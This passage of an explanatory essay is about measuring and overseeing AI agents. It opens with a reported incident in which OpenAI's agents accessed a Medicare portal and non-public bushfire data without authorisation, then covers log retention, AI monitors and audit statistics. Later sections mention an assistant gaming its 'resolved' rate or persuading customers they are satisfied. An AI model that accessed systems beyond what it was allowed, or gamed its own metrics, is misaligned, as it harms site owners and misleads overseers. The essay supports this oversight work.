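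The next 29 days of delay had a different cause. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said it had since learned that sharing partial information was better, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A fuller log might have helped OpenAI establish the facts sooner, but the company already knew enough in August to send a warning.

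Services Australia then caused further delays. Its staff checked the inbox once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email.

Much less is public about the records on the Australian side. A web server can log the requests it receives, and such a log might have revealed the access in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it. The government later published its review's recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the server failed to record the access or recorded it but nobody checked the log. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach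 "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

The server's log would also help to check OpenAI's account. The company wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. That conclusion is only as reliable as the agent's log, which belongs to the company whose conduct is in question. A complete server log showing the same requests would make the conclusion much more credible.

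The Infosecurity Magazine piece contrasts this case with a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Monitoring software detected unusual network traffic, and staff contained the incident within an hour. The comparison shows that an immediate alert is more useful than a log that someone may read later. But the two situations were different, because the institute was monitoring its own test while OpenAI had to search billions of past runs.

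As its review continued, OpenAI discovered on 29 September that its agents had also obtained non-public historical data on bushfires from a New South Wales government website in June, about three months earlier. It notified the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026). The company took days to report this discovery, rather than weeks as it had before.

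### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains duties to keep logs, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that employers use to select job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Three articles matter here:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation.
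- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, again for logs under their control.

Other laws, especially on data protection, can override both retention periods. The duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment in force since July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

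Article 12 names specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The article does not expressly require a hiring tool's logs to include the summary that the recruiter read, so an employer and its supplier might each keep six months of logs and still be unable to reconstruct how an applicant was rejected.

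These rules probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare agent even if the incident had happened in Europe. Research on medical spending isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the Act exempts much of the testing that companies do before releasing a system. The logging articles probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund agent either.

In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

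The effect of a reporting deadline would depend largely on when the clock starts. If a law gave companies three days from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare access by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, but the law would not have shortened the 55 days before discovery. Such a rule could also discourage companies from searching their logs, since a company that finds nothing has nothing to report. Another recommendation, to explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, may reduce that problem.

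### Joining logs from different systems

Even when every organisation keeps a log, investigators have to work out which entries belong to the same event. Software engineers do this with tracing, which gives each request an identifier that is recorded by every system that handles it. If the agent, the order system and the payments system all stored the same identifier for the $240 refund, an investigator could retrieve the whole sequence with one search. If each system used its own number, she would have to match entries by time and amount, which becomes unreliable when the shop issues several identical refunds a minute.

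Many companies connect agents to their systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that replaces separate connections for each supplier. Its July 2026 release let companies control from one place which agents may use which systems. But Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. Companies can add their own tracing, but logs from different companies may not match.

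Duraphe acknowledges that the access control is an improvement. In the refund example, it could establish that the agent was allowed to use the payments system that morning, but not what the agent had read before it asked for the money.

### The privacy objection

The most useful field in an agent's log is often the most intrusive. When an agent handles a refund, the information it reads may include the customer's address, her purchases and whatever she wrote about her finances. An agent that sorts someone's email reads messages from people who have never dealt with the company that runs it. Logging all of this creates another collection of private information that employees can misuse and criminals can steal.

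Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits such copying. Organisations must keep personal data "limited to what is necessary" for their purpose, and generally may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. A possible future investigation is a weak justification for storing every customer's messages indefinitely. Security and investigating harm are legitimate purposes, but a company must still explain why it needs each field and for how long.

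Deleting logs can also destroy evidence that investigators need. The agents accessed the New South Wales website in June, and OpenAI found out on 29 September. If the company had deleted its logs after 90 days, even a record from the last day of June would have been gone by 28 September. Keeping logs for six months would have preserved the June records until December, but OpenAI has said that its review could take several more months, so it could still be under way when those records were deleted.

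A company can reduce the conflict by keeping some fields longer than others. The shop might keep tool calls, permissions and approvals for two years, and the full context for six months unless someone opens an investigation. After a year it could still establish that the agent refunded $240, who approved it and what summary she saw, but not what the agent had read. The shop would lose useful evidence, but much less than if it deleted everything at six months.

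TechTarget recommends unalterable logs to protect evidence from tampering. But the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, which is hard to honour in such a log. A shop can address this by storing the customer's text separately and putting only a reference and a digital fingerprint of the text in the permanent log. It can then delete the text, and until then the fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed it.

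Fuller logs can expose employees too. A record of what each reviewer saw and how long she took to approve it helps an investigator after an accident, but a manager could also use it to rank reviewers by speed, which would encourage them to approve requests without reading them. The shop could prevent this by restricting the approval records to investigations.

### Nobody can read it all

OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI estimates, according to Elbalad News' *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*, that one person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 66 million years to read that much English text. The company therefore uses AI models to search the data, on about 7,000 dedicated processors and at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

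Checking agents while they work also takes extra computing. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That may be reasonable for an agent with internet access, since an alert can stop an action that a later review could only document. Infosecurity Magazine suggests matching the logging to the risk, so that an agent that summarises public documents needs less than one that moves money.

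Reading a random sample of runs doesn't work well for finding rare events. If 200 of a company's 2 billion past runs involved unauthorised access to someone's website, a random sample of a million runs would have only about a 10% chance of including even one of them.

An AI reviewer can read every run, but it will also raise false alarms. Suppose there are 200 bad runs among about 2 billion. If the reviewer catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, it produces 180 correct flags and about 200,000 false ones. Checking every flag at five minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for nine people.

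Logging a well-chosen field can reduce this work more than logging additional text. Suppose the company had logged every outside website its agents contacted, and only 2 million runs, including all the bad ones, had contacted a site run by a government or another organisation on a watch list. The same reviewer, applied only to those runs, would raise about 200 false alarms alongside the 180 correct flags, and one person could check them all within a week. The list of websites would also contain much less private information than the full text of every run.

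OpenAI's review narrows the search in a similar way, by looking for cases where models reached or changed websites, or handled passwords and other credentials. A search like this can find the kinds of harm its designers had in mind. It would not find the double refund, because the shop's agent used only permitted tools and an employee approved the payment.

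## How can unmeasured outcomes be brought into view?

To find a double refund, someone has to compare the conversation with what happened afterwards. No shop has the resources to check every conversation this way, but it can check an audit sample of a few hundred picked at random.

### An audit of 400 conversations

In the month described earlier, the shop's assistant handled 10,000 conversations, and the software marked 8,000 of them "resolved". Suppose staff now draw 400 at random, look for refunds in the payments system, and phone the customer when the records leave any doubt. The software had marked 320 of the 400 "resolved", and 240 of those customers (75%) had in fact got what they needed. So had 8 of the other 80 (10%). The estimate for the whole month is

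0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 62%

The standard error is

√(0.8² × 0.75 × 0.25/320 + 0.2² × 0.10 × 0.90/80) = 2.05 percentage points

and 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 66%. The audit also answers a question that the log left open: about one in four of the "resolved" customers had not been helped. A month with a million conversations would need hardly any more audits for the same precision.

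The result depends on finding out what happened in nearly every sampled case. Suppose staff can't determine the outcome for 40 of the 400 customers, and 223 of the other 360 (62%) had their problem solved. The share for all 400 could be anywhere from 56% to 66%, before any allowance for sampling error. Following up with the last 40 customers would improve the estimate more than sampling another 400 who are just as hard to reach.

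Rare events are a problem here too. If 50 of the 10,000 conversations ended in a double refund, an audit of 400 would include only two on average. Staff could instead audit 200 of, say, 500 conversations that mention a bank and 200 of the remaining 9,500. Each double refund found in the first group would count as 2.5, and each in the second as 47.5. This keeps the estimate unbiased, although finding just one in the second group would change it a lot.

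An audit also goes out of date. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises the "resolved" share to 85% by ending conversations sooner, and only 65% of the customers counted as resolved get what they need. If the shop still used last month's 75%, it would report that the share of all customers who got what they needed had risen from 62% to 65%, when it had actually fallen to 57%.

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined cost as a proxy for medical need. Across all patients, cost wrongly indicated need in 37% of those who had none and missed need in 38% of those who had it. Among patients enrolled in the care programme, these rates were 64% and 13%, probably because closer supervision leads to more bills. If a hospital measured the error rates before starting the programme, they would be wrong for the patients it then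 enrolled.

### Combining a few audits with many AI labels

The shop could ask a language model to read all 10,000 conversations and judge whether each problem was solved. That is cheap, but the model makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to use such labels without trusting them. Let f be the AI's label for a conversation and Y the audited truth, with 1 for solved and 0 for not. With N unaudited conversations and n audited ones, the estimate is

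θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

The first sum is the AI's answer for the conversations nobody audited. The second is its average error where staff know the truth.

Suppose the AI labels 70% of conversations as solved, in the audit sample and elsewhere. Among the 400 audited conversations, it calls 36 unsolved problems solved and 4 solved ones unsolved, so it overestimates by 32/400, or 8 points. The corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%. Its margin of error is

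1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

which comes to 3.1 points. The shop would have to audit about 920 conversations to get the same precision without the AI.

| What the shop uses | Estimate | Apparent margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Resolved" status alone | 80% | ±0.8 |
| AI labels alone | 70% | ±0.9 |
| Audit alone | 62% | ±4.8 |
| Audit and status | 62% | ±4.0 |
| Audit and AI labels | 62% | ±3.1 |

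The two wrong estimates have the smallest margins because their margins allow only for sampling error. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who make the same mistake when planning a study, by treating predictions as true labels, will choose too small a sample.

A later refinement, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the predictions by a weight λ. When λ is 0, the predictions have no effect on the estimate, and when λ is 1, the method is the same as the formula above. The first calculation in this section in effect gave the status column a weight of 0.65, the difference between 75% and 10%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. With a well-chosen weight, the shop loses little by using a bad AI reader beyond the money spent running it.

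Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, trace the idea to statistical work on missing data that predates current AI systems. Their general formula has the same form as the doubly robust estimator for decision logs, with the random selection of conversations for the audit replacing the assistant's random choice between replies. They say a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question if the AI is reasonably accurate.

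If the shop skipped the audit and compared several AI models instead, agreement between them would be weak evidence, because their developers train them on overlapping data and they tend to make mistakes on the same items. There is also no obviously correct model or prompt to choose. Dell and Rambachan cite a replication of annotation tasks from 21 published studies in which a handful of rewordings could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant. An analyst who tries many prompts can therefore find the answer she hoped for. With an audit, the choice of prompt mostly affects the margin of error, provided she doesn't tune the prompt on the 400 conversations used in the audit.

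The value of the audit, like that of any label, depends on how staff define "solved". If they count a problem as solved when the refund arrives, they will include refunds that took three weeks and six emails.

### Early signs of late outcomes

Auditors can't check outcomes that haven't happened yet. If the shop wants to know whether a new assistant keeps customers for a year, it must wait a year or predict the answer from earlier measurements. The surrogate index, developed by Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, combines several early outcomes to predict the later one.

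An analyst first uses old records to learn how early signs relate to the late outcome. Say that 70% of customers who bought again within a month were still customers a year later, compared with 30% of the rest. She then runs a short experiment. With the old assistant, 40% buy again within a month, and with the new one, 50% do. The index is

- old assistant: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%
- new assistant: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

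so she predicts a gain of four points after a year.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out what this requires. The experiment must assign people to the two assistants at random, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics. Old records must also show the same relation between early signs and late outcome as holds now. The assumption most likely to fail is surrogacy. Write A for the assistant a customer gets, S for the early signs, X for what the shop knew beforehand and Y for the late outcome. Surrogacy requires that

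P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X)

The assumption is that once the analyst knows a customer's early signs, also knowing which assistant the customer had wouldn't help her predict the late outcome. This could fail if the new assistant hands out vouchers that expire after a month. More people would buy within the month, but the extra buyers may be no more loyal than before, in which case the four points would not be real.

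### The CAST trial

Medicine has a deadly example. After a heart attack, many patients have premature heartbeats, and those with more of them are more likely to die. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that hope in the late 1980s. Before random assignment, its doctors checked that a drug suppressed each patient's premature beats, so everyone in the main comparison had already shown this early sign of success.

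After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the summary in Journal Watch. The organisers stopped that part of the trial early.

Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) explain the likely mechanism in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Flecainide slows the electrical signal through the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, the slowed signal can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. The drug therefore affected survival separately from its effect on premature beats, so those beats failed as a surrogate for survival. Two patients with equally few premature beats on a recording had different chances of dying if only one took the drug.

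CAST does not prove that the drug harms everyone, because most of its patients had had a heart attack within the previous month and many had weakened hearts. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have since applied the result too broadly, though the newer evidence they cite for selected patients is mostly observational.

### How often do early signs mislead?

For online services, early signs seem to predict long-run outcomes better than CAST might suggest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run, and suspected that published work exaggerates such reversals because they are interesting. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest early sign, the short-run value of the outcome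 itself. A study of 200 experiments at Netflix found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

Two months is short, however, and the cases where the direction does change are important here. The workshop found that many of them involved changes to content quality. Facebook switched off some of its penalties for clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks. By three months, it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's.

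*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how an average can hide such a reversal. Suppose 80% of users are loyal and 20% are thinking of leaving. A change leads the loyal users to spend ten more minutes a week on the service. It leads the others to spend five fewer, and one in ten of them to leave. Average use rises by seven minutes a week (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5), but the service loses 2% of its users.

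Combining several early signs makes surrogacy more plausible, since each may capture another route to the late outcome. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index of such signs, based on only one month of data, matched the effect on 18-month revenue. Choosing a policy directly by early revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison of index-based policies with policies based on the true outcome had little statistical power. Their experts were also wary of complicated indices, because managers want to know why a number moved and stop trusting it when nobody can explain the change.

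### Waiting for the real outcome

The workshop's experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. The best-known design comes from Google. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company measured "ads blindness", the tendency of people who see poor advertisements to stop clicking on them.

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer wasn't enough, because the immediate effect of extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and those variations can be larger than the slow effect of learning. The engineers therefore added a final period in which both groups saw the same ads. If people who had seen more ads for months still clicked less than the others, the difference had to come from what they had learned.

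A second design gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, the software picks a fresh group of people who usually see the standard number of ads and shows them the larger number for that day only. They see the same kind of page as the long-term group but haven't had time to adapt to it. Suppose the fresh group clicks on 10 ads per 100 pages and the long-term group on 9.4, so the long-term group has learned to click 6% less. If the extra ads raised revenue by 4% at first, and revenue is proportional to clicks, the extra ads eventually reduce revenue by about 2% (1.04 × 0.94 = 0.978).

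Google's studies usually ran for about three months. In ten of them, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, with a learning rate shared across the studies. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. They worked on the team and their account gives no revenue figures, but an advertising company would be unlikely to halve its ads on weak evidence.

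Such curves also show how little a short test can reveal. The experts in Sigerson's workshop said that, on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the curve is exponential, the share of the final effect visible after t months is

1 − (1/2)^t

A one-week test would then show about 15% of the effect, and a three-month test 88%. Some effects take even longer to appear. On the music service Pandora, increasing advertising could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months.

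Long experiments are expensive and rarer than short ones, and teams tend to stop the ones that go badly, so the completed experiments over-represent mild changes. Averages of active users also leave out people who quit during an experiment, which can make a harmful change look harmless unless the analyst counts everyone originally assigned. A company that replaces its AI model every few months may no longer use the model by the time a year-long study of it ends. The company can still learn how well early signs predicted the result, which helps it judge the next model if that one works in a similar way.

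### Questions without a field

Every method so far starts from an outcome that somebody has thought of. The customer who spent twenty minutes looking for the chat window would not appear in any audit of chats. To find her, the shop would have to sample customers from its list of orders and ask them an open question such as "What happened after you noticed the charge?"

A few interviews can reveal a common problem. If 5% of customers have had some experience and would mention it, 60 random interviews have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one customer in a thousand has had the experience, the same chance requires about 3,000 interviews. Complaints work better for rare harms, because the people affected identify themselves.

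The same self-selection means that complaints can't be used to count how many people had a problem. Suppose the shop receives 90 complaints about slow replies and 10 about double charges. If 30% of customers who get slow replies complain, but only 2% of those charged twice do, because most never check their statements, then 300 people had slow replies and 500 were charged twice. A manager who ranked the problems by complaints would wrongly conclude that slow replies were more common.

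Incident reports have a similar weakness, because staff tend not to report events that they expect to be blamed for or have come to regard as normal. If a company has 100 incidents in one year and staff report 10% of them, it receives 10 reports. If it then promises not to punish people who report, and the next year staff report 40% of 60 incidents, it receives 24. Reports more than double even though there are fewer incidents, so a target for fewer reports would reward staff for not reporting.

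Interviews, complaints and reports are good for discovering an outcome, which a company can then define, add to its log and count in an audit sample. Testers who felt that OpenAI's 2025 update of GPT-4o was slightly off had noticed something OpenAI had no score for. OpenAI could have agreed on a definition of it and checked a few hundred random conversations to estimate how often it occurred.

AI is making this kind of enquiry cheaper. Dell and Rambachan describe AI-run interviews and methods that search free text or images for patterns nobody has named. In one study, researchers used defendants' police photographs to predict whether judges would detain them, and found that grooming and a heavy face helped to explain the decisions, though court files have no field for either. Such searches can easily turn up chance patterns, so the researchers checked theirs on photographs they had kept out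 of the search. AI-run interviews still miss customers who refuse to take part.

### Acting before the answer arrives

The shop will often have to decide before any of this is complete, but it can still limit the possible harm to an unmeasured outcome.

A guard metric is a figure that nobody tries to improve but that can stop a launch if it gets worse. Deaths served this purpose in studies of English waiting times. The shop might choose the share of customers who dispute a charge with their bank within 30 days. Guard metrics often track rare events, and small tests can easily miss changes in them. If the true share rises from 2% to 3%, a test with 1,000 customers in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. With 4,000 in each group, it would do so about 80% of the time. A result of "no significant change" in the smaller test is therefore weak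 evidence that the share hasn't risen, and it is safer to launch only when the data rule out a rise that the shop would consider serious. Adding more guard metrics makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change would set off at least one 64% of the time.

Weaker optimisation protects outcomes that have no guard. Instead of installing the version with the highest "resolved" rate, the shop could pick at random from the top tenth, or stop improving the rate once it is good enough. Meta did something like this when it aimed to keep its reward-model win rates below 65%. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, options in the top 1% by score had an average true value of 1.88, while the top 10% would average 1.24. The shop would therefore give up a third of the benefit to protect against thicker-tailed errors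 that it may not have. That seems worthwhile when the worst case is severe, but not for a choice like the colour of a button.

The shop can also release the assistant in steps it can roll back, starting with 1% of customers and expanding if nothing goes wrong. But it has to expand slowly enough for the outcome to appear before everyone has the assistant. If the shop doubles the number of customers every week, all of them have it after seven weeks, so an effect that takes 60 days to appear would show up too late to stop the rollout. Restoring the old software also doesn't undo the new version's effects. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within days, but it couldn't reverse any impulsive decisions users had made in the meantime.

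### Won't each new measure become a target?

If "resolved" lost its meaning under pressure, the audited share of solved problems could too. An example from the workshop on long experiments illustrates the danger. Engagement at seven days predicts engagement at 60 days, so a team sends everyone a notification every seventh day, and the early measure stops predicting the later one.

An audit is harder to game than a status column, because staff check the refund itself and the assistant can't predict which conversations they will pick. But an assistant trained on audit results might still learn to persuade customers that they are satisfied, which would fool an auditor who relies on phone calls.

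Using audits to choose between versions of the assistant also distorts the results, even when nobody cheats. Suppose 50 versions all solve 62% of problems, and the shop audits 400 conversations for each. Luck alone would lift the best result to about 67%. A fresh audit of the winner corrects for this, and the shop should keep some audits out of training and selection altogether so that it has at least one figure nobody has optimised against.

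### The burden of measuring

Measuring takes time from the people who do it and from those they ask. At 15 minutes each, 400 audits a month take 100 hours, and customers who wanted a refund may not want a phone call. This is a good reason not to survey everyone. With a random sample, only 4% of conversations lead to an audit, and many of those need no call. AI labels can reduce the number of audits further. If no result would change what the shop does, it shouldn't run the audit at all, especially since audit files also put customers' privacy at risk.

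The burden of data entry also falls unevenly. Managers usually decide what to record, while support staff and nurses fill in the forms. Each extra field takes time away from customers or patients, and that lost time is rarely recorded.

### Goods that scoring can damage

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects in his book *The Score* that some things get worse when people score them. As an essay in DT Next summarises his argument, people create metrics to compare large numbers of different things conveniently, and the metrics then shape what people pursue. Standard measures leave out what is distinctive about each case and can make workers seem interchangeable.

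A customer might mention that she is cancelling an order because her husband has died, and an employee might write her a kind reply. If the shop starts scoring kindness, employees will learn which phrases earn points. Customers will then receive sympathetic replies more often, but each one will mean less. A better measure wouldn't solve this, because part of the original reply's value was that nobody had asked the employee to write it.

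The objection is strongest against scoring individuals continuously and rewarding them for the result. It is weaker against an occasional anonymous survey or a few long interviews, from which the shop could learn whether customers feel well treated without scoring any employee. If the shop doesn't measure kindness at all, it may neglect it in favour of whatever appears on the dashboard. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that the shop can protect kindness without scoring it, by reducing the bonus for the number of chats so that an employee doesn't lose money by taking ten minutes over one reply.
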